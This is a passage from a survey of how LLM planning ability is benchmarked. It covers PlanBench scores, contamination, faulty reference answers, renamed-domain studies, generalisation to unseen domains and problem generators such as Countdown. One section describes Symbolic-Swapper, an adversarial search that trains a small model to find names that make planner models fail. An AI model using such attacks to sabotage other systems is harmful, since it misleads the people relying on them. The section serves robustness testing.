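The marking may be part of the explanation. The study used GPT-5-mini as an LLM judge to compare each answer with a reference plan, instead of executing the answer with VAL. Such a judge can reject a valid plan because it differs from the reference. When the judge marked GPT-5.4's answers three times, the scores varied by 6 to 10 points on the four PlanBench sets. This variation is large, but far smaller than the 70-point gap to Gemini-3-flash.

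Reasoning settings could account for more. In *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a planning benchmark in Bengali, models that reasoned before answering scored between 80.3 and 98.7 percent, while models that answered directly scored at most 30.9 percent. A score of 28 percent would be unsurprising if GPT-5.4 ran with little or no reasoning.

In some of the systems with the highest PlanBench scores, the language model only translates the problem into PDDL, and a classical planner finds the solution. With a planner and a few rounds of repairs, GPT-5.4's average rose from 28 to 97.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues trained a small 7-billion-parameter model to do the translation and reached 98 percent in Blocksworld. A weakness of this method is that the planner solves whatever problem the model has written down, even if it is easier than the original. Across four problem sets, the system succeeded on 70.8 percent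 of problems, but the rate fell to 66.3 percent when Zhang and colleagues also required the translation to be faithful.

A Stanford database of test results, which includes PlanBench answers from 42 systems, still lists the benchmark as not saturated. That may be right under the definition used by Akhtar and colleagues, which requires the top five models to score close together, so one model near the ceiling is not enough.

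The evidence on more recent models comes from other tests and is mixed, and a high score on one planning benchmark does not guarantee a high score on another. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 98.7 percent on *BANGLAPLAN* in October 2026, when the benchmark was new. Its few wrong plans mostly broke ties differently from the reference answer, whereas a small model's wrong plans mostly violated hard constraints. The runner-up, GPT-6 Luna, scored 85.1 percent, so the test could still separate models. *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of spatial problems about how things connect and enclose one another, was much harder. The best model on it, GPT-5.6-Sol, averaged 59.8 percent on the planning tasks and 73.4 percent on tasks that only required recognising such relations.

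### Leaked problems

Contamination is easier to suspect than to prove. The clearest case is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Researchers use it as a small planning test because each operation changes which numbers are left. Katz and colleagues point out that the usual dataset was scraped from a puzzle website, 4nums.com, and that a companion set of mini crosswords was scraped from another site.

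The list has 1,362 puzzles, ordered by how long people take to solve them, and researchers usually test on puzzles 901 to 1000. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) used those hundred to allow comparison with earlier work, and *ReasonBENCH* still used them at the end of 2025.

The website already lists every solvable puzzle in the game. Four numbers from 1 to 13 can be chosen in 1,820 ways, ignoring order, and exactly 1,362 of these have a solution. Holding back some puzzles would therefore not help, and a generator could only produce the same ones again. New puzzles require different rules, such as the varying targets of the related game Countdown.

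All this shows only that models could have seen the test, not that they remember it. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) notes that the dataset contains no solutions, so they had to be computed. A model trained on the problems alone would gain little. It would also need to have seen worked answers, though these are easy to find for such a popular puzzle.

Hu and colleagues tested directly for memorization by giving GPT-4 the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of a PDDL domain file and having it write the rest. They then looked for runs of ten tokens that matched the original, allowing up to four mismatches and ignoring PDDL keywords and variables. The average match rate was 0.47 for the domains in two earlier studies but only 0.04 for those in Text2World.

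This finding concerns one model from 2023 and only the rules of domains, which a planning test normally supplies in the prompt anyway. Katz and colleagues cite it as proof that frontier models have memorised PDDL, but a model can memorise the rules of Blocksworld without memorising any plans. The Text2World domains also came from public sources, and the low figure for them shows that publication alone evidently did not lead GPT-4 to memorise a file. It would therefore be wrong to treat every public benchmark as equally compromised.

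### Faulty items

Some benchmarks mark correct answers as wrong. In Natural Plan, Google's set of trip, meeting and calendar problems, the reference answers to the trip problems count a travel day towards both the departure and arrival cities, so four days in Rome and three in Oslo fit into six days. Someone who counts the travel day only towards Rome needs seven days and cannot fit the trip into the six requested.

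*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* traced poor trip scores to this ambiguity after a manual check. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had counted the travel day only for the city of departure. GPT-5-mini scored 2 percent on trips and 88 percent on calendars. GPT-5.4 shows the same pattern, scoring 5.3 percent on trips compared with 98.4 percent for Gemini-3-flash. If GPT-5.4 counts travel days the same way, most of that 93-point gap reflects the counting convention rather than a difference in planning ability.

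Some of the calendar problems are faulty in a different way, because they have several valid meeting times but the answer key lists only one. A checker that tests a proposed time against everyone's diary would accept any valid time, just as VAL accepts any valid plan.

Translating planning problems into natural language also introduces errors. An early version of AutoPlanBench turned the action "get-pop", which means fetching a soda, into "get population of an object". Kokel and colleagues tried having a language model write the descriptions for ACPBench, found them unreliable, and had five researchers write them instead. Language models are also unreliable at finding errors. When Hu and colleagues compared a model's error reports on generated domain rules with those of human annotators, Cohen's kappa was 0.10, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

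Such faults are also common outside planning. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, a category that includes contamination, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. Faulty items also lower the highest score a model can reach by answering correctly. If 5 percent of the reference answers are wrong, the best models may cluster at 95 percent, and a model that scores higher has probably learned the wrong answers.

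### Two abilities behind one score

Even when a benchmark has no faulty items, a single overall score can hide differences between tasks. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined this with ACPBench Hard, a version of ACPBench in which models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. It has 1,040 items, 130 for each of eight tasks. Some tasks concern a single step, such as listing the actions that are possible now or the facts that change after an action. Others concern everything that could happen later, such as whether a fact can ever become true. One of these later-looking tasks asks for landmarks, which are facts that must hold at some point in every plan. In the earlier three-block example, "A is clear" is a landmark, because no one can pick A up while C sits on it.

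They tested eleven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters. Most of the models answered the items under three conditions: directly, after reasoning step by step, and as an agent that kept notes in four files, which listed states still to explore, states already visited, dead ends and candidate answers.

The analysis extends the Rasch model from one ability to two. Huang and colleagues gave each model abilities θ₁ and θ₂, gave each item difficulties b₁ and b₂, and multiplied the two chances of success:

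p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Because the formula multiplies its factors, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. If the factors are 0.9 and 0.2, the model succeeds 18 percent of the time. Raising the 0.9 to 0.99 adds less than two percentage points, but raising the 0.2 to 0.6 triples the success rate. The rival formula adds the two abilities before applying σ, so strength in one does compensate for weakness in the other.

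The product formula predicted held-out answers better than a single ability did. Accuracy rose from 84.7 to 86.1 percent, and the average prediction error, measured as negative log-likelihood, fell from 0.357 to 0.325. The additive version was hardly better than a single ability. Using three or four abilities reduced the error only slightly further.

Huang and colleagues also cite AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that reward fit and penalise extra parameters, as evidence for two abilities rather than one. The BIC result is not valid, because it depends on too small a sample size. BIC's penalty is the number of parameters times the logarithm of the sample size, and the published values imply a sample size of 9, although the study had well over 9 combinations of model and condition and a thousand items for each. With a sample size of 10 or more, the same fits would favour a single ability.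 The remaining evidence for two abilities is AIC, the held-out predictions and the way the two abilities behave.

The two abilities do behave differently. The single-step tasks and checking whether a given plan works depend mostly on the first, which Huang and colleagues call operational reasoning. It rose steeply with model size and with step-by-step reasoning. In a regression, the coefficient for model size (on a logarithmic scale) was 4.34 for operational reasoning and 0.07 for the second ability, structural enumeration. Step-by-step reasoning and note-taking both slightly lowered structural enumeration. The hardest task for that ability was judging which actions can ever become possible. Accuracy on this task was about 3 percent for free-form answers and 63 percent for yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50 percent.

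In a further experiment, Qwen3.5-27B was given a complete list of what could be reached from the start, and its accuracy on reachability questions rose from 56.9 to 70.0 percent. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, so the improvement came from the list's content. When the model had to write a program to produce the list itself, accuracy fell to 35.4 percent, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly or explored it badly. The complete list did not help with landmark questions (53.8 percent before, 52.3 after), which is some evidence against the idea that a single missing skill explains the difficulty of all the hard tasks.

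The main limitation is that the tested models had at most 27 billion parameters and included no proprietary models. Performance on structural enumeration stayed flat across these models but may improve in larger ones. Models that solve new Blocksworld problems with hundreds of blocks may have acquired this ability, or the method for solving Blocksworld may not require it. Running ACPBench Hard on frontier models would help to decide between these possibilities.

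### Why a score rose

The share of PlanBench problems that models solve rose from about a third to nearly all in a few years. Models may have become better at searching for plans, or they may have learned a set procedure for Blocksworld, seen the published problems, or practised on similar ones. Practice on similar problems can raise scores even if the benchmark has not leaked. Zhao and colleagues found that scores on TravelPlanner and ChinaTravel rose after they trained models on their generated problems. Longer reasoning and a change of marking method can also move a score by tens of points. All of these changed over the same years, so a survey that lists scores by model and date cannot show which of them caused the rise.

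The link between age and saturation has the same problem. An older benchmark has had more time to leak and more developers tuning models against it, but more generations of better models have also been tested on it. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not identify the cause.

Gemini-3-flash did as well on renamed Blocksworld and Logistics problems as on ordinary Logistics, so it was not relying on familiar words such as "block" or "truck". But a model could have learned the renamed problems too, because they are also a fixed list that has been public for years.

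## Controlled comparisons: the same models on familiar, fresh and renamed problems

Researchers can investigate why a model gets a particular score by keeping the model fixed and changing the problems. Some have drawn new or larger problems from a familiar domain, others have replaced the names, and one group tested a model on domains left out of its training. These changes usually alter more than how familiar the problems are. Larger problems need longer answers, and random strings take up more tokens than English words, so a model can do worse on new problems even if it never memorised the old ones.

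### What the 600 problems left out

Valmeekam and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind in September 2024, about a week after OpenAI released o1-preview. The model is long out of date, but later studies have kept most of the design. On the 600 standard Blocksworld problems, the best earlier language model, Llama 3.1 405B, had reached 62.6 percent. With 97.8 percent, o1-preview appeared to have all but mastered the domain. Other problems gave a different picture:

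| Problems | Number | Solved by o1-preview (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 600 | 97.8 |
| The same, misleading words as names | 600 | 52.8 |
| The same, random strings as names | 600 | 37.3 |
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks | 110 | 23.6 |
| Logistics | 200 | 94 |
| Logistics, random strings as names | 200 | 52 |

The version with misleading words is PlanBench's "Mystery Blocksworld", in which picking up a block becomes "attack" and one block "craves" another instead of being on it. It had been public for two years, so Valmeekam and colleagues made the random strings themselves in case o1 had seen the published names. The model's score fell further, from 52.8 percent with the misleading words to 37.3 percent with the random strings. However, they also changed the prompt from an English description to full PDDL, which earlier models had handled less well. The drop could come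 from contamination, the prompt format, the random strings, or all three.

The 110 longer problems kept the same names and rules and changed only the size. The shortest plan for each had 20 to 40 steps, compared with 2 to 16 in the standard set, and most of the problems that o1-preview solved needed fewer than 28. Size may not be the only cause of the failures, because the early version of the model also seemed to have a cap on its hidden reasoning. Its token use levelled off on harder problems, and it may have reached the cap on some that it could otherwise have solved.

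The renamed problems also changed the ranking of models. Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6 percent of standard Blocksworld problems, and the smaller o1-mini solved 56.6 percent. On the renamed version, Mystery Blocksworld, with the same type of prompt, Llama solved 0.8 percent and o1-mini 19.1 percent. Someone choosing between them by their standard scores would have picked Llama, which depended more on familiar words.

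Valmeekam and colleagues also made 100 of the small instances unsolvable by adding a requirement to each goal that contradicted the rest of it. In 27 cases, o1-preview correctly answered that no plan existed. In 54 it gave a complete plan, which had to be wrong, and in the other 19 it returned an empty plan or a dot. When the names were replaced with random strings, it identified 16 of the 100 impossible goals and also declared 11.5 percent of the solvable problems impossible. The original list could not have revealed any of this because every problem on it has a solution.

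### Fresh problems with up to 477 blocks

Corrêa and colleagues applied the same idea to stronger models and much larger problems. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, using the competition's size settings. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt contained the two PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains (Gripper and Logistics) and a checklist of common mistakes. VAL checked every plan.

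Three classical planners ran on the same 360 tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. They were LAMA, the usual baseline in studies of language models, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, ahead of Scorpion Maidu with 234 and DecStar with 227. GPT-5 solved 205 and LAMA 204.

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced the name of every action, fact and object with a random string. Planners don't use the meaning of names, so renaming doesn't change their scores. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45.

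| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children, some with allergies) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (an elevator) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary vehicles collecting data) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
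| Sokoban (pushing boxes through a maze) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

The totals combine very different results across domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu in four domains and lost in the other four. Corrêa and colleagues observe that language models do best where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Spanner, a worker walks a one-way path to a gate and needs one spanner per nut, so picking up every spanner on the way is always enough. LAMA, which has to search for a plan without knowing this rule, solved only 15 of the 45 tasks. Blocksworld can also be solved by a fixed procedure, which Gemini often follows. Beating a planner there shows that a model can carry out a very long procedure without error, but not that it searches better.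 The planners kept a clear lead in Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner can never come out, and in Rovers, where up to 29 vehicles share the work.

Gemini's overall lead of 11 tasks therefore depends on which domains are in the test. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would be ahead by 10. Treating the eight domains as a sample of all possible test domains gives a lead of 3.1 percentage points with a standard error of about 9.6. The word "rival" in the paper's title is a fair summary, but "outperform" holds only for these 360 tasks. The resource limits are also hard to compare. The planners ran on one processor core and solved some tasks within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1, another tested model, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run.

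With renaming, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks and GPT-5 solved 53 fewer. Gemini's reasoning is visible, so Corrêa and colleagues could check whether it had recognised the original domains. It regularly recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, for example by identifying that the rules described boxes on a grid. It never recognised the other four. Gemini lost seven tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its high score on the renamed tasks, it should have lost far more in the domains it did not recognise. The comparison is rough, since the two groups contain different domains and each model had only one attempt. In Transport, Gemini solved four more tasks with random names than with real ones, which suggests how much a single domain's score can vary by chance.

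The length of the text changed as well as the names. Gemini used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536. It may have run out of tokens on some of the 14 lost tasks.

Neither this study nor the o1 study compares results on published tasks with results on fresh tasks of the same size, so neither measures how much recall helped on the published ones.

Fresh, harder problems revealed a strength in this study, whereas with o1 they exposed a weakness, as critics of fixed lists usually expect. PlanBench could not have shown this strength, because a model that solves every five-block problem may fail at ten blocks or manage several hundred. The earlier verdict that language models cannot plan was accurate for the models it was based on. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20. But the verdict was wrong as a claim about language models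 in general, and showing that required new problems hard enough to keep top scores below the maximum.

### Taller towers and a disguise

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, pushed Blocksworld further with Gemini 3 Pro. They wanted to know whether the model finds the shortest plan as well as a valid one, so they built problems whose shortest plan has a simple formula. Each block that belongs in the goal tower starts in a different stack. With k goal blocks, the shortest plan has

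C = 2 × (number of blocks lying on top of goal blocks) + 2(k − 1)

actions, since each obstructing block takes two actions to remove and each goal block except the lowest takes two to place. Three goal blocks with 5, 2 and 4 blocks on top of them need 2 × 11 + 2 × 2 = 26.

In one series the number of goal blocks rose from 4 to 220. LAMA failed from about 25 onwards, while Gemini 3 Pro still found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100. Bohnet and colleagues then rewrote the problems as abstract operations on a graph, without blocks, stacks or a table. On this version, Gemini began to fail occasionally at around 90 goal blocks and failed consistently after 150. The rewriting thus reduced Gemini's performance, though only modestly given the size of the problems. Unlike a change of names, it also changed the form of the task into one that will rarely have appeared in a model's training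 data.

Their claim that Gemini's plans stay on the theoretical optimum whenever it succeeds is too strong. By their own figures, Gemini solved about 58 percent of the problems in this series but only 21 percent with a shortest plan, so roughly a third of its valid plans were optimal. When they put two goal blocks in each stack, which breaks the simple one-stack-at-a-time method, the success rate stayed the same, but the share of shortest plans fell to 10 percent and typical plans were 25 to 35 percent too long. The model could still reach the goal, but the efficient method only worked on problems built to suit it.

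### How much the choice of names matters

Most studies use a single renamed version of each domain, but scores depend heavily on which names are chosen. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, gave the same 300 four-block puzzles 15 different sets of names. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, solved 96 percent of the puzzles with ordinary names. With the replacement names, its score ranged from 5 to 47 percent, depending on the set.

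The most harmful names were those that made sense together in another setting, such as gardening or a court case, or that suggested reversible pairs like "open" and "close". Unrelated or abstract words were less harmful. With random strings, however, QwQ-32B recognised the task as Blocksworld, translated the strings back and needed about 2,000 tokens per puzzle instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's training data included some disguised version of Blocksworld. Evaluators who choose random strings because they carry no meaning may therefore be using the disguise that models can most easily decode.

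A renamed version uses only one of many possible sets of names, just as a question in the counting experiments of Ball and colleagues uses one of many possible wordings. Averaging scores over several sets of names would give a more reliable result.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, varied the amount of renaming instead, replacing 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the action and fact names in 40 small Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 27, 25, 19, 15 and 16 of the 40. Since the problems are the same at every level, a harder sample cannot explain the fall from 67.5 to 40 percent. Even if the endpoints are treated as independent samples, they are about 2.6 standard errors apart. With 40 problems, the differences between adjacent levels are too small to interpret.

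Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model can interpret the names, but their set-up allows more mundane explanations. They capped every answer at 2,048 tokens, including the reasoning, and meaningless names probably take more tokens. A misspelled name also counts as a failure, even if the plan is otherwise right, and nonsense words are easier to misspell. They report that the extra failures were malformed actions and actions that were impossible at that point, but only the second kind is clearly a planning error.

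### Names chosen to cause failure

If some names hurt planning performance far more than others, a program can search for the worst ones. Obadinma and Zhu (2026) built such a program, Symbolic-Swapper, in November and describe it in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*. A small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, proposes a complete set of new names for a domain. A program inserts them into a problem, and a target model tries to solve it. If the target fails, the small model earns 2 points plus a bonus for names far in meaning from the originals. It loses points for formatting mistakes and duplicate names. Occasionally, another model reviews a failed attempt and writes a note about which names caused confusion, which the small model may receive in a later round. Over many rounds, the small model learns what kind of name causes failure.

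The search used DeepSeek-V3.2 as its target. Obadinma and Zhu then tested the resulting names on DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from 2025, with 250 problems per condition. They deliberately kept the three tasks easy: walking up to an object on a small grid, fetching a key and unlocking a door, and Blocksworld with at most five blocks. A symbolic solver confirmed that every renamed problem still had a solution. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when the models answered directly.

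| Task and model | Original names | Random words | Searched-for names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to object, DeepSeek-R1 | 97 | 94 | 29 |
| Go to object, o4-mini | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| Unlock, DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 73 | 14 |
| Unlock, o4-mini | 93 | 57 | 16 |
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89 | 56 | 33 |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92 | 44 | 40 |

The models also worked with three kinds of help: feedback from a verifier with up to three tries, a step-by-step mode with an observation after each action, and a method in which the model writes the problem as code for a solver. The largest single drop was with the solver method, where DeepSeek-R1's score on the unlocking task fell from 98 to 3 percent because the model has to understand the names before it can write the code. Step-by-step observation helped the most on the simplest task, where DeepSeek-R1's score fell only from 100 to 92 percent.

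Across the 24 combinations of task, model and method, the average success rate was 89 percent with the original names, 72 percent with random words and 41 percent with names found by search. The relative loss reached 70 percent in 8 of the 24 combinations, so the figure of over 70 percent in the abstract describes the worst cases. When o4-mini answered Blocksworld problems directly, the search added little to the drop caused by random words, but in the step-by-step mode it lowered the success rate from 47 to 20 percent.

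Name length cannot be the main reason for the failures. On the go-to-object task, the searched-for names averaged 14.5 characters, compared with 9.5 for random words and 6 for the originals, but the names DeepSeek-R1 failed on were shorter on average than the ones it handled. Similar-looking names may matter more. In one failed Blocksworld problem, two blocks had names of almost forty letters that both began with "improvisational", and the model submitted a plan that it had already found to be wrong. The marking may also have added some errors, since GPT-4.1-mini had to extract the plan from each answer and faced the same odd names.

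An average over random renamings estimates how a model performs with a typical unfamiliar vocabulary. A search for the worst names shows how far performance can fall, which is useful to someone worried about sabotage or an unlucky choice of names. Such a search is less suited to ranking models, because names tuned against one model may be harder for related models than for others. DeepSeek-R1 did lose slightly more than o4-mini on average, 50 points against 46.

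### Reading or planning

All these renaming studies face the objection that failure on problems with renamed terms such as "attack" and "craves" has two possible explanations. The model may be unable to plan without familiar words, or it may plan well enough but lose track of what the words stand for. People would also find Blocksworld harder if the blocks had names like "improvisationalfurnacehypnoticsuggests", but that would not show that they cannot stack blocks.

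There is good evidence that models do worse on renamed problems partly because they have trouble understanding the unfamiliar names. Obadinma and Zhu asked the models to guess an ordinary name for each strange one, rewrote the problems with those guesses and tested again. On the go-to-object task, o4-mini recovered the meaning of 82 percent of the names, and its success rate rose from 60 to 98 percent. In Blocksworld it recovered only about half of them, and its success rate rose from 40 to 64 percent. DeepSeek-R1's rose from 33 to 55 percent. Kharlapenko and colleagues got a similar effect by changing QwQ-32B's internal representations. They recorded how the model represented the renamed actions late in successful attempts, after it had worked with them, and inserted these representations near the start of new attempts. Accuracy rose from 33 percent to as much as 43 percent.

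A glossary helped GPT-4, an older model, much less. When Valmeekam and colleagues added a translation of the Mystery terms to the prompt, GPT-4 solved only 10 percent of the problems, compared with about 34 percent on standard Blocksworld. The reasoning models had an easier task because their problems had been fully rewritten, so they did not have to translate while planning.

Obadinma and Zhu reply that renaming is a diagnostic, comparable to testing an image classifier on blurred pictures, and do not claim that planning should be independent of language. They argue that two models can score the same on ordinary problems even if one tracks the state and the other relies on associations such as "pick up" being followed by "hold", and that only renaming will distinguish them. They add that arbitrary names are common in practice. Company software may expose hundreds of functions under machine-generated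 identifiers, and robots can learn actions that have no natural name, all of which a classical planner handles without trouble.

The reply justifies running the test, but a low score is still hard to interpret. Under unfamiliar names, a model can fail because it misreads the problem, plans badly or runs out of tokens, and a pass-or-fail result doesn't distinguish these causes. A high score is easier to interpret because it requires both reading and planning. The 231 renamed tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro solved are therefore better evidence that it can plan without familiar words than GPT-5's 152 are that GPT-5 cannot. Evaluators could narrow down the causes of failure by having each model translate the names first and reporting the scores before and after translation.

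### Domains left out of training

Outsiders do not know which domains a commercial model was trained on, and the eight in the study by Corrêa and colleagues all come from a public competition. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, themselves. They generated 40,000 training problems with plans, 4,000 from each of ten competition domains, then tested the model on 1,000 new problems from the same domains and 500 from two others, Rover and Briefcase.

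The model produced valid plans for 82.9 percent of the new problems from the ten familiar domains and for none of the problems from the two unfamiliar domains. It had not seen any of the test problems, because the program that generated the data removed duplicates. An evaluation that generated fresh problems on demand from only the ten familiar domains would not have revealed the model's failure on the other two.

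Belcamino and colleagues found that on the unfamiliar domains the model mostly wrote correct PDDL and seldom broke a precondition, but it went in circles or wandered without getting nearer the goal. Its grasp of how actions work carried over to the new rules, but its ability to choose actions that make progress did not.

They also tried three changes to the training. One replaced all names with neutral codes, different for each problem, and lowered the average on familiar domains to 71.4 percent. Another removed step numbers and brackets from the plans without altering their content, and the average fell to 72.2 percent. In Blocksworld, this change lowered the score from 90 to 4 percent. However, the training was unstable. The standard version had scored 96, 50 and 90 percent on Blocksworld after successive passes through the data, and each result comes from a single run.

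The third change replaced imitation with a reward from VAL. The model first made one pass through the example plans in the compact format. It then wrote several plans for each problem and received a reward of 1 for a valid plan, 0.1 for a legal plan that missed the goal, −0.1 for a plan with an impossible action, and 0 for unreadable output. Its score rose from 51.9 to 80.1 percent after only half a pass through the data, though each pass took about five times as long. The score on Blocksworld recovered to 92 percent.

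Rewarding valid plans did not improve results on the unfamiliar domains, where all versions of the model scored zero. Generators and validators are now used for training as well as testing, so a developer can train a model on a domain with the same generator that an evaluator later uses to test it. Fresh problems will not reveal that training.

With no successes in 250 problems per domain, the Wilson intervals for Rover and Briefcase end at 1.5 percent. The result is firm for those two domains, but they are too few to support a claim about all others. They may also be harder than the ten used in training. Corrêa and colleagues found Rovers among the worst domains for every frontier model they tested, and Belcamino and colleagues do not match the two groups for difficulty. Even after training on thousands of Satellite problems, their model scored only 16 percent in that domain. The model is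 also very small by current standards, and practice on ten domains may be too little for general planning skill to develop, as they acknowledge. Repeating the experiment with a larger model and a few dozen domains would show whether the gap closes, but it would require writing more problem generators.

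## Generators with exact checkers: how problems are made and how hard they turn out to be

Ideally, a generated problem has a solution and is about as hard as the generator's settings are meant to make it. Both depend on how the generator picks the start and the goal.

### Three ways to make a problem

The simplest way to generate a problem is to draw the start and the goal separately. *Toward a General Framework for Evaluating Per-Domain Generalization* (Müller, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) describes two competition generators that do this. The Transport generator puts trucks and packages in random places, connects all the places with random roads and gives each package a random destination. The Blocksworld generator builds two random arrangements, with a bias towards towers. These problems always have a solution, since a truck can get anywhere in Transport and the hand that moves the blocks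 in Blocksworld can take any arrangement apart.

Random Sokoban layouts aren't guaranteed to be solvable, because a box may be stuck in a corner. The generator therefore has to run a planner on each problem and discard those the planner can't solve. But a planner may run out of time on a problem that is hard rather than impossible, so this filter also removes some of the hardest problems. Müller and colleagues use a quicker test, which checks whether the goal could be reached if actions never made any fact false. A problem that fails this test is impossible, but one that passes may be impossible too, and no efficient test works for every domain. Separate sampling also produces mostly typical cases, so a solver that fails only on unusually long roads will hardly ever be tested on one.

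Another method is to take random legal actions from a start state and use all or part of the final state as the goal. This random walk is itself a plan, so the problem must be solvable. However, random actions often undo earlier ones, so the length of the walk is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest plan. If three blocks start on the table and the generator takes four actions, each chosen with equal probability from the legal ones, the walk ends back at the start 22 percent of the time and two actions away 61 percent of the time. Only 17 percent of walks produce a problem that needs all four actions, compared with half of problems if the goal were picked at random from the 12 other arrangements.

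A generator can also work backward from the goal. In Sokoban, it can put the boxes on their targets and pull them away, and every start it reaches this way has a solution. If it explores all states in order of distance from the goal, it also finds the length of the shortest plan from each one, but this works only when there are few enough states to store. Random backward steps wander just as forward ones do, so many of the starts they produce are close to the goal.

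PDDL goals usually list only some of the facts, which makes working backward from them riskier. Katz and colleagues warn in their position paper that doing so creates "spurious states", which are invalid or unreachable. Suppose the goal is to have A on B and B on C, and the last action was to stack B on C. Just before that, the hand held B, C was clear and A was already on B. The PDDL rule for stacking allows this, but the hand can only pick up a clear block, so it could never be holding B with A on top. If a generator used this state as a start, VAL would accept the one-step plan "stack B on C", because it checks the actions and the goal but not whether the start is possible.

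### Countdown

Katz, Kokel and Sreedharan (2025), in *Seemingly Simple Planning Problems are Computationally Challenging*, built a generator for Countdown, a number game from a British television quiz. In their version, the player has to combine all the given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. The Game of 24 is the special case with four numbers and a target of 24. One of its puzzles is 3, 4, 5, 6:

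| Step | Operation | Numbers left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 1 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 4, 6, 8 |
| 2 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 4, 6 |
| 3 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 |

In Countdown, the state is the list of numbers left, and each action replaces two of them with one. Some mistakes are therefore permanent, unlike in Blocksworld, where a player can repair any mistake. Someone who starts with 3 × 6 = 18 is left with 4, 5 and 18, which cannot make 24, and the 18 cannot be split again. Every solution for n numbers also has exactly n − 1 steps, so the game cannot test whether a model finds short plans.

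New problems are easy to obtain. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports about 12 million solvable instances of the six-number game, compared with 1,362 for the Game of 24.

The simplest generator, a forward walk, would combine the numbers at random and use the result as the target. This favours results that can be reached in many ways. With 2, 3 and 4, and only whole numbers allowed as intermediate results, there are 34 sequences of operations. Five of them give 5 and three give 24, while 11, 18 and 20 come up once each. Katz and colleagues therefore choose the target that occurs least often, which here would be 11, 18 or 20. They compare the number of solutions per problem under their method with the numbers for two earlier generators, one from the paper *Stream of Search* and one from Reasoning Gym, a library of training problems. They present the comparison as showing an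 advantage of their method, but publish the counts only as a graph.

A lucky guess is less likely when the target is rare, but the solution can still be easy to find. For example, the only way to make 11 is 2 × 4 + 3, which most people would spot quickly.

Katz and colleagues tested three language models on the familiar Game of 24 puzzles and on new four-number problems. They asked for a direct answer, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or used Tree of Thoughts, in which the model proposes several next steps, rates them and continues from the best. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in at least one of five attempts.

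| Method | Problems | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 24 Game | 6 | 7 | 38 |
| Direct answer | new | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Step by step | 24 Game | 8 | 32 | 48 |
| Step by step | new | 2 | 7 | 13 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 24 Game | 83 | 90 | 77 |
| Tree of Thoughts | new | 28 | 40 | 20 |

With more than four numbers, all three methods scored below 10 percent. The models were Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

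Every model did much worse on the new problems, whichever method it used. Katz and colleagues suggest that the models had probably seen the old puzzles in training, but this explains at most part of the drop. Llama solved 90 percent of the old puzzles with Tree of Thoughts but only 7 percent when asked directly. If it had memorised most of the answers, it should have solved more of them directly. Recall seems a better explanation for DeepSeek's results, since it solved 38 percent of the old puzzles and 5 percent of the new problems when asked directly.

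The new problems are also harder by design, because their targets have few solutions, while 24 has many factors and is easy to reach. A fairer comparison would use new problems with targets other than 24 but as many solutions as the old ones.

The best results came from AutoToS, a method in which the language model writes a search program and the computer runs it. AutoToS needed fewer than five calls to the model for the whole data set, and every solution the program returned was correct.

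### More numbers, easier problems

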